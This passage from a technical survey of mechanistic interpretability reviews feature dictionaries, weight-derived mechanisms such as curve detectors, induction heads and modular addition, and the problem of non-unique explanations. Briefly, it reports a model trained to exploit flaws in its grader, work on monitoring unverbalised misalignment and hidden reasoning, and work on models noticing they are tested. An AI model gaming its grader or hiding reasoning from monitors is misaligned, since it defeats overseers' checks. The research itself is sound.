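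A feature that appears in only one run may still be genuine. The model may have more genuine features than either dictionary can hold, so each run could find a different selection. Two runs could also divide the same activations differently. For example, one might have a "New York" feature while the other has "US city" plus a remainder. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. A feature that appears in every run isn't necessarily genuine either, because a consistent penalty could produce the same merged feature each time.

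### Comparisons with simpler methods

Studies from 2025 tested whether dictionaries are useful. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 113 datasets, including some with few examples or wrong labels, where a short list of meaningful features ought to help. Adding probes built on autoencoder features to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared ways to detect concepts in Gemma 2 models and to steer the models towards them. Prompting was the best way to steer, and the difference between average activations on text with and without a concept was among the best ways to detect it. Autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

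In the third study, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training examples. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes on autoencoder features, though autoencoders specialised for chat closed about half of the gap. The team then gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a similar mood across the field in 2024 and 2025, when different teams reported different maps of the same model and practical uses generally failed to beat simpler methods.

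These results are evidence against using the features as detectors. They are weaker evidence about whether the features are the model's own units, because a probe learns from labelled examples and can use information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A probe could therefore outperform the dictionary even if every feature in it were one of the model's own units.

### Replies and improvements

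Defenders of dictionaries reply that a probe can only find what someone has thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues expect that coming up with the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it. In one case, they examined a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. Features for those flaws were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the flaws were irrelevant. The researchers hadn't expected this, and a probe trained only on relevant conversations could easily have missed it.

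The poor steering result may come partly from choosing the wrong features. Later in 2025, Dana Arad and colleagues distinguished features that respond to a concept in the input from features that promote it in the output. Discarding features with little effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with methods trained on labelled data. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 likewise reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. A feature's label is usually based on the inputs that activate it, so the label is a poor guide to the feature's effect on the output.

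Other researchers have tried to deal with absorption using "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to rebuild the activations on its own. A general feature like "US city" therefore has to cover New York in the smallest dictionary. This provides features at several levels of generality, but a person still chose the levels.

None of these improvements establishes that a model computes with the features. To establish that, researchers would have to change a feature by various amounts in the real model and correctly predict how each later component responds, preferably more accurately than they could with a rival way of dividing up the same activations. The Texas swap is a coarse version of this test, since it changes a whole group of features and checks only one answer.

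### The laboratories in late 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the goal that dictionaries were meant to serve, which was to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had long held this goal but had turned over the past year to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misalignment that they don't put into words. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

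The June 2026 *Circuits Updates* from Anthropic calls sparse autoencoders valuable and introduces a new variety. Anthropic's researchers now also read middle layers without a dictionary. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the Jacobian lens by sorting activations into clusters, fitting a separate table of derivatives to each, and largely discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. In their tests, the new version found the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

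Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), it announced that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where it could measure success. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said he had been influenced partly by Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. The team still supplies other researchers with dictionaries. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin used the team's Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, which have 16,384 features per MLP block, to map which features of Gemma 3 are active together.

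Cammarata, at Goodfire, considers feature dictionaries and replacement models unnecessary, given his view of neurons. Goodfire had earlier joined Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others in a project to replicate and extend the work on attribution graphs. Neuronpedia published the project.

Ameisen and colleagues note that the same procedure can build graphs from MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, although the neurons were harder to interpret in their comparisons. A graph that included every neuron would need no error nodes, because the neurons already produce the block's output exactly, but it would still need an explanation of the attention patterns. Lindsey and colleagues themselves doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best units in the long run.

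## Mechanisms derived from the weights

Researchers who use a feature dictionary explain one network with the help of a second network's weights. Some researchers instead work directly from the original network's weights, just as one can derive the tent from the sum network for exclusive-or. The work is slow, and nearly all the successes involve very small networks or small parts of larger ones.

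### Curves assembled from lines and smaller curves

Ten units in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer respond to curves, each at a different orientation. They are the best-documented case of features in one layer being built from features in another.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) first checked what the units respond to by studying one unit across its whole range of activation, not just at its strongest. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit. Images that activated it strongly almost always contained a suitable curve. But the unit was active in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and many of the weak cases had no obvious curve. When the researchers weighted each image by the activation it caused, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation. They attributed the rest to labelling mistakes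 and noisy images.

Some drawn curves activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average activation on photographs. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one unit's activation fell as the next one's rose. But the units are fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift their activation by several standard deviations.

The weights show how the units do this. Before the ReLU, a curve unit at position p has the value:

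z = b + Σᵢ Σ_δ wᵢ(δ) · aᵢ(p + δ)

Here i runs over the units of the previous layer, and δ over the 25 positions of a 5×5 grid, so the 25 weights from each earlier unit form a small picture. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues looked at these pictures for early curve detectors, which respond to smaller and rougher curves. If an early detector has the same orientation as the later unit, its positive weights lie along an arc, so the later unit adds up evidence that the image bends the right way at each point of the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. Line detectors also contribute.

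*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows that a curve unit's pattern of weights rotates with the unit's orientation, so someone who understands one unit largely understands the others. The paper illustrates this with four units chosen for their clean weights.

The researchers tested their account by writing the weights themselves. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides by Olah (2020), describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared these hand-written neurons with the learned ones on drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of angles and radii. The hand-written version has about 50,000 parameters and handles changes in colour and texture less well than the original.

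I consider this a verified mechanism for how the units respond to angle and radius, because someone who had misread the weights could hardly have written a working copy. A harder test would be to put the artificial units into InceptionV1 and measure how well the later layers still recognise photographs.

The account also leaves out many small weights that nobody has explained. It treats two successive convolutions as one, ignoring the ReLU between them. The ten units don't cover all orientations evenly. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that fill some of the gaps and had been missed by studying only single neurons.

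In later layers, the evidence is thinner but closer to the textbook story. *Zoom In* describes a car unit with positive weights from window detectors at the top of its grid and from wheel detectors at the bottom. It also describes separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which run over three layers and inhibit each other before later units combine them. Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. That confirms the detector matters, but nobody has written a working dog-head detector by hand. In 2020 Olah's team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". This work might be easier to continue in the retrained InceptionV1, whose late neurons are more legible.

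### Copying with two attention heads

In a 2021 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic derived a mechanism called the induction head from the weights of a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before.

Suppose the name "Okoro" consists of two tokens, "Ok" and "oro", and the text so far is "Okoro waved. Then Ok". The model should predict "oro", and does so in three steps:

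1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "oro" attends to the token before it, and adds to the stream there the information that this token was "Ok".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "Ok" looks for a position that follows an earlier "Ok", and finds "oro".
3. The induction head copies "oro" to the output.

The second layer needs the first layer's result. In the first layer, the key at "oro" depends only on that token and its position, so it contains no information about which token came before it.

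The weights allow a check that doesn't involve running the model. Take a current token with vector x, and an earlier position whose previous token has vector y. The part of the attention score that depends on both is:

score(x, y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V y

W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices of the previous-token head, and W_K and W_Q are the key and query matrices of the induction head. If the account is right, the score should generally be high when x and y are the same token. Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in the product of the matrices. The heads also work on random tokens repeated in the same order, as the account predicts, even though the model never saw this kind of text in training.

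In a 2022 paper in the same series, Catherine Olsson and colleagues explored the hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a pattern from the prompt. They had causal evidence for small models without MLP blocks, but for larger models the evidence was mostly that the heads and the ability appeared at the same point in training. The derivation explains exact copying, but the same heads may also do other things in a large model.

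### Addition on a circle

The most complete derivation of a learned algorithm is for a network that adds numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all pairs of numbers, and it learned to add the remaining pairs correctly.

The network places each number on circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number n sits at the angle 2πkn/113, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. With w = 2πk/113, it then combines the two inputs using the identities from school trigonometry:

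cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The output weights contain cos wc and sin wc for every possible answer c. Multiplying and adding gives:

cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc = cos w(a + b − c)

The network does this for several frequencies and adds the results, so the score of answer c is:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

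A cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here that requires k(a + b − c) to be a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, a + b − c must be a multiple of 113. Therefore, only the correct answer scores 1 at every frequency.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would then score cos(2π/113) = 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. Using several frequencies widens the gap, because a number that is close to the right answer on one circle is far from it on another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers, which are off by 16, score 2.59.

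The weights fit this account. The input vectors consist almost entirely of sines and cosines of a few frequencies. The matrix from the MLP neurons to the output has about ten important directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The formula for the score accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores.

Nanda and colleagues then tested the account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise that made the answers slightly worse. They also replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple formulas, each using sines and cosines of a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%.

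However, those formulas came from fitting the neurons' activations. The derivation explained what the MLP block produced, but not how its ReLU units multiplied cosines.

### A second way to add

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found later in 2023 that similar networks can use a different algorithm. They called the earlier algorithm the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". A pizza network also places numbers on circles, but it starts by averaging the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates.

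Suppose a is at 20° and b at 80°. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 50°, and doubling this angle gives 100°, the sum. But if a is at 20° and b at 200°, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The score at one frequency is therefore roughly:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

When the points are opposite, the first factor is 0 and the network has to rely on its other frequencies. The score of the right answer should therefore depend strongly on the difference between a and b in a pizza network but hardly at all in a clock network, which gives a test for telling them apart. Zhong and colleagues found both patterns. Networks whose attention was fixed to weight all positions equally used the pizza algorithm, those with ordinary attention tended to use the clock, and some seemed to run several imperfect algorithms side by side. Circles in the input vectors occur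 with both algorithms, so they are not enough to show that a network uses the clock.

In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explained how the MLP block of a pizza network doubles the angle. Let θ be the direction of the midpoint. Then:

∫₀^2π ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) · cos(2φ − wc) dφ = ⅔ cos(2θ − wc)

Since 2θ is w(a + b), up to whole turns, the right-hand side is the score the network needs. Each neuron computes the ReLU term for one value of φ, and its output weight supplies the other cosine. Adding up the neurons' contributions approximates the integral, as adding thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. No single neuron doubles the angle, so a list of neuron labels would not have shown how the network does it.

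Even the frequencies a network learns can depend on chance. *Grokking on modular addition*, a log of training runs on Hugging Face, describes runs with the same random seed that learned different frequencies because of tiny rounding differences.

### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

Jason Gross and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a good explanation of a network should make it possible to prove something about the network with little computation. They score an explanation by the accuracy that the proof guarantees and the computation needed to check it.

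Their test case was a small transformer that outputs the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves that its accuracy is about 99.9%, but requires no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof can use the mechanism, in which the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The proof then only has to check how badly smaller numbers could interfere. Proofs whose computation grew with 64³ instead of 64⁴ guaranteed an accuracy of about 95%. A type that needed less computation guaranteed a little over 80%, and some others guaranteed much less. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 random seeds, and more faithful explanations tended to give better guarantees.

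Noise weakens the guarantees that the shortest proofs can give. These proofs replace a weight matrix with a simple pattern plus a remainder that looks random. Suppose the remainder causes 1,000 errors of size 0.01 with random signs. Most of the errors will usually cancel, leaving a total of about 0.3. But a proof that doesn't check the signs must allow for all the errors having the same sign, which gives a total of 10. The gap grows when several such matrices are multiplied together. A proof can therefore rest on a correct explanation of every pattern in the weights and still guarantee almost nothing.

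### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train networks whose weights are easier to read. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers then removed every component that a simple task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss.

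One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. An early neuron is active on any quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the quotation. Every connection in this circuit is visible in the weights.

Another circuit estimated how deeply brackets were nested by averaging a signal over the whole context. From the weights, the researchers predicted that a long context would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and they used this to fool the model.

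Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They also can't show that an ordinary model uses the same circuits.

### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weight matrices into simpler pieces without changing the model. Early versions in 2025 recovered known mechanisms in toy networks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues scaled the approach up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

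They write each matrix as a sum of products of two vectors:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each product, or subcomponent, measures how much of the direction v_c is in its input and outputs that much of u_c. A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this form, so training minimizes the number of subcomponents needed for each token. The rest must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output.

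"Any combination" matters because subcomponents can cancel out. If one adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both has no effect but removing only one does, so the rule counts both as necessary. During training, a program also searches for the most damaging permitted combination, so the decomposition can't pass just because typical removals are harmless.

The result used about 10,000 subcomponents, and each token required 205 of them on average. Giving the method more subcomponents hardly changed how many it used, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features they were given. This is some evidence that the number used reflects the model rather than the number available.

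The decomposition still loses a lot. The original model's loss was 2.71, and it rose to 2.94 when only the necessary subcomponents were left. The original model had already reached that level after about 12% of its training. The search for damaging combinations also succeeded if it ran for long enough:

| Steps of the search | Change in the model's predictions (KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
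| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, replacing the model with uniform guessing among its 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, because a search can make many small errors add up when they would normally cancel. Noise causes the same difficulty for compact proofs. Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how much robustness is enough.

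Some subcomponents behave as their descriptions predict. One pair makes the model attend to recent tokens across several attention heads, and removing the pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention. A "previous-token head" may therefore be only the most visible part of a mechanism that several heads share. In another case, removing two MLP subcomponents lowered the probability of a closing angle bracket from 0.547 to 0.046.

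The researchers also edited the model by hand. They chose a subcomponent that reads the first character of emoticons, such as a colon, and changed its write direction to the one for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The researchers say they picked a favourable case, and fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects. Still, they made the edit from an understanding of the weights, without training the model on examples of the new behaviour.

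They have not yet derived how the subcomponents combine. Their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent affects another on a given text, but nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. The method also needs a helper network to predict which subcomponents each token requires. The helper's residual stream is 2,048 numbers wide, compared with 768 in the model being explained.

### Reaching larger models

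In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) worked with a much larger model by checking each piece locally. They trained subcomponents to reproduce the output of a single matrix, using a feature of the model's activations to switch each one on and off. They decomposed one matrix each in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, using 2 billion tokens of text per matrix.

In Gemma, a judge model was 62% accurate at picking out the odd example from those that activated a subcomponent, compared with 20%, no better than guessing, for the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. In a separate analysis of GPT-2 small, the method found pieces of weights that match known roles in the indirect-object circuit. For instance, a piece that marks duplicate names in one head feeds a later S-inhibition head.

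The local check makes the method practical but provides weaker evidence. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, because their tests of it gave mixed or negative results. The matrix from Qwen-3-8B also has only about 17 million weights, or 0.2% of the model.

The table compares the main cases by size.

| Network | Approximate number of parameters | What the weights explain |
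|---|---|---|
| Largest of four numbers | Under 10,000 | The whole task, with a proof of about 95% accuracy |
| Addition modulo 113 | 227,000 | The whole task, apart from some noise |
| InceptionV1 | 7 million | Curve detection, with a hand-written copy of 50,000 parameters |
| Four-layer language model | 67 million | Parts of a few behaviours |

As of late 2026, the four-layer model seems to be the largest language model in which anyone has decomposed all the attention and MLP weights this way. Qwen3-32B has almost 500 times as many parameters, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about 15,000 times as many. A mechanism doesn't have to grow with the model, and a large model may well use only a handful of components to close quotation marks. But the two networks whose whole task researchers have explained each do a single arithmetic operation, with few enough possible inputs that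 a computer can check them all.

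## Whether an explanation is the only one that fits

More than one explanation can pass every test that researchers set. Sometimes the explanations describe the same computation under different names, which is harmless, but sometimes they give conflicting accounts of how the network works.

### Different weights, same function

The harmless kind is easy to produce. Take the sum network for exclusive-or, multiply the second neuron's input weights and bias by 4, and divide its output weight by 4:

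Original: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Rescaled: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ½ ReLU(4x₁ + 4x₂ − 4)

On (1, 1), the second neuron now has the value 4 instead of 1, but it still subtracts 2 from the output. Any positive factor c works, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). We can also list the neurons in a different order, as long as each keeps its own weights. The 512 MLP neurons in the network that adds modulo 113 have 512! possible orders, a number with 1,167 digits.

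Reordering and rescaling only relabel an explanation. The second neuron is still active only when both inputs are on, and removing it has the same effect as before. But a claim that depends on raw size, such as "this is the most important neuron because its activations are the largest", may no longer hold after rescaling. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes causal representation learning, a field that typically aims to recover hidden variables "up to" reordering and rescaling, which means it counts all these versions as one answer.

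Other changes to the weights do alter the explanation. For inputs between 0 and 1, this network gives exactly the same outputs as the difference network:

2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 1

The difference network has one neuron for each direction in which the inputs can differ. In this network, the second neuron passes on the difference plus 1, and the first corrects the result when x₁ is larger. Reordering or rescaling the neurons can't turn one network into the other. If we set the first neuron to zero on the input (1, 0), the difference network outputs 0, while this one outputs −1. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that networks with the same outputs can respond differently to interventions.

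### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Interventions don't always identify a single explanation, even within one network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or. It was small enough for them to list its possible circuits and check which explanations met the field's usual criteria.

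They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that got every answer right. To interpret these circuits, they labelled each neuron with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and required the labels to fit together from one layer to the next. The circuits had an average of 536 valid labellings each, 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. The test is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. A researcher copies some of the network's hidden values from a run on one input into a run on another, and makes the same swap for the matching variable in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

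The sum network shows how two algorithms can both pass. The first algorithm checks whether at least one input is on (P) and whether both are on (Q), then answers 1 if P is true and Q is false. We match P to the first neuron and Q to the second. If we copy the values of Q and the second neuron from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (1, 1), the algorithm's answer changes to 1 and the network's output changes to 2. If we count any output above ½ as a 1, these results agree, as do those of all the other swaps, so the algorithm scores 100%. This rounding hides the earlier evidence against the label "at least one input is on". The second algorithm counts the inputs that are on and answers 1 if the count is one. It also scores 100% if we match the count to both neurons together.

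Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on their network and found 159 ways to place them in it with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

Some of these disagreements matter more than others. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings of one circuit in another network. The first two differ only in how the output gate would treat a combination of values that no input produces. But a neuron in the first hidden layer computes "not both" in half the labellings and "neither" in the other half. That neuron has three levels of activation, for zero, one or two inputs on, and its label depends on which levels count as "on".

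Larger networks had far more explanations that fit. As each hidden layer grew from two to five neurons, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures leave out networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement.

Training had less consistent effects. Training to a very low loss modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of placements for each. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the total number of labellings from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations. Training a network to compute more gates at once reduced the number of explanations up to four gates,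 but further gates made no clear difference.

More realistic data doesn't necessarily leave only one explanation that fits. Exclusive-or has only four input pairs to test explanations against, and a richer task might rule out more of them, so Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 circuits that worked on the values coming from the earlier layers. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the full network has at least 3,209. This result doesn't show how many explanations a language model has.

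### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction is the theory behind interchange interventions. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's hidden states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that an intervention on one has the same effect as the matching intervention on the other. Early work matched each variable to its own group of neurons. Atticus Geiger and colleagues later allowed a variable to correspond to directions in activation space, which they found by training a rotation of the layer's activations.

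The definition doesn't require the mapping to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when it can be any reversible function φ. To make a swap, we apply φ to a layer's activations on both inputs, exchange the chosen coordinates, and convert the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h₁), φ(h₂)))

They proved that under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, if we test it with interchange interventions. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that leads to it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

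These conditions make the result possible because they let the mapping carry out the algorithm. If every input produces a distinct activation, each activation identifies its input, so φ can compute the algorithm's variable from it. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can return an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The network only has to give each input a distinct activation and be able to produce each answer.

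Sutter and colleagues found that mappings like this can be learned in practice. Their task was to choose the right name in sentences about two people. The algorithm they tested checks whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second and answers with the other one. In Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, nonlinear mappings reached 100% interchange accuracy even when the models' weights were random. The theorem doesn't cover the random models, because it assumes that the network gives the right answers and these models couldn't do the task at all.

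Some matches failed. On a task that compares two pairs of vectors, an algorithm that only copied the first vector stayed at about 50%, apparently because the mapping wasn't powerful enough. The name mappings also failed on test sentences with names they hadn't been trained on. The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs.

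One could allow only linear mappings, which are too simple to carry out most algorithms themselves. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear mapping's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, while the most powerful nonlinear mapping scored almost perfectly throughout training. Limiting the test to linear mappings can therefore provide information that allowing any mapping can't.

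A restriction to linear mappings in particular is harder to justify. One argument is that neurons and attention heads begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs, so they can immediately use a property that lies along a direction, but not one that takes an eight-layer mapping to extract. But later layers are nonlinear too, and researchers have found some features that networks don't encode linearly. Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them to favour linear encoding, but that they can't justify this formally. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may learn part of the task. Makelov and colleagues' misleading MLP direction was also linear.

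A linear restriction is therefore an assumption about the network that needs its own evidence. Testing the mapping on unfamiliar inputs and on untrained copies of the network would provide some. If the mapping works just as well on an untrained copy, its success on the trained network is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

### The same picture from different insides

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies a different form of the problem, in which two networks behave alike but differ greatly inside. It uses small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, and recording a hidden neuron's value at every pixel produces a picture of that neuron's whole behaviour.

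Kumar and colleagues' main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where users "bred" images by choosing the ones they liked from sets of 15. A program then altered the networks that generated them to produce the next set. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network as an ordinary stack of layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture by gradient descent.

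The two networks produce skulls that look the same, but their hidden neurons differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden neurons produce irregular patchworks, with no clear symmetry until the output. Changing single weights in the evolved network could open the mouth or make one eye wink, while changing weights in the trained one distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" and "entangled" because it seems to represent the skull's two sides separately and mix features that should be independent.

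The layer-by-layer story describes the evolved skull network much better than the trained one, so a network can produce a well-structured output without building it from well-structured parts. But the comparison doesn't show that training usually has this result. Each network draws only one picture, which hardly requires learning what skulls have in common. The evolved network also descends from a long series of networks that people selected, whose pictures were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls.

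Kumar and colleagues selected which weight changes to show, but they also released the full set. They mixed the trained network's neurons into new axes to see whether it would look orderly. It still looked disordered, and moving its weights in random directions still broke the picture. This makes it unlikely that they had chosen the wrong axes, but it doesn't rule out every other description.

Later work suggests the contrast is less sharp. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the trained copy of another Picbreeder image, of a butterfly, as "nearly identical" to the original, so not all these pairs match exactly. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human users with vision-language models. The resulting skull network's output changed fairly smoothly as its weights changed, but the network had no neat controls for the eyes or mouth. *Compositionality Emerges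 in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find well-organised solutions within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns.

The link to language models is mostly an analogy. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave 10 for three chickens, two ducks and four geese, which suggests that it didn't use one general method of addition. GPT-4 got both right, but as the skulls show, we can't tell from correct answers alone whether its method had become more unified. How a network is organised internally may still matter for later learning. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) studies this using pairs of networks with the same output. Its main claim, as given in the title, is that well-organised networks are better at keeping what they have learned.

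### Proposed standards of evidence

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, released in December 2025, proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. The name comes from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons. Saliency maps, probes and autoencoders can produce similarly convincing results when applied to untrained networks.

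The paper's basic remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on B networks with random weights and calculate:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely match the trained network's score. If B is 100 and every random network also reaches 100% interchange accuracy, p is 101/101 = 1, and the trained network's perfect score is no evidence of anything it learned.

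This control greatly changed some probe results. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they didn't reliably beat probes on 100 random versions of the model at any layer. Probes for parts of speech reliably beat the random versions only at the middle layers. As in the earlier tests on untrained networks, the probes detected real information that the trained layers hadn't necessarily computed.

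An explanation can beat a random network without being the only one that fits, as an example in the paper shows. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons A and B, and outputs 1 if either is on. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, as does one with only B or one with both. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no rule that treats them alike can break it.

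More interventions can distinguish between the explanations. If we set A to 0 when X is 1, the network still outputs 1 because of B. The circuit with only A predicts 0, so it fails this test, and the circuit with only B fails when we set B to 0 instead. Only the circuit with both neurons passes every test. When no available experiment can distinguish between the remaining explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

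Researchers could also state the assumptions that connect their experiments to their conclusions. Lin and Liu (2026), in a separate paper titled *Position*, follow the practice of economists and propose a rule for causal claims: researchers should list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a pathway the model normally leaves unused. Lin and Liu stress that a high faithfulness score doesn't by itself show that the proposed mechanism is the right one.

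Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. A second check of 30 papers also found no such section, but it used only titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to reveal one. Lin and Liu also chose the ten papers deliberately, so the results don't show how common the omission is. Stating an assumption gives other researchers something specific to test, though it doesn't make the assumption true.

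In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) have a more limited goal: to find out whether two models share an explanation without first writing it down. They make variants of each model by changing components that don't seem to matter for the task. If the two models work the same way, each model's activations should be about as similar to the other model's as to its own variants'. A score of 1 means the comparison can't distinguish the models, and 0 means it always can.

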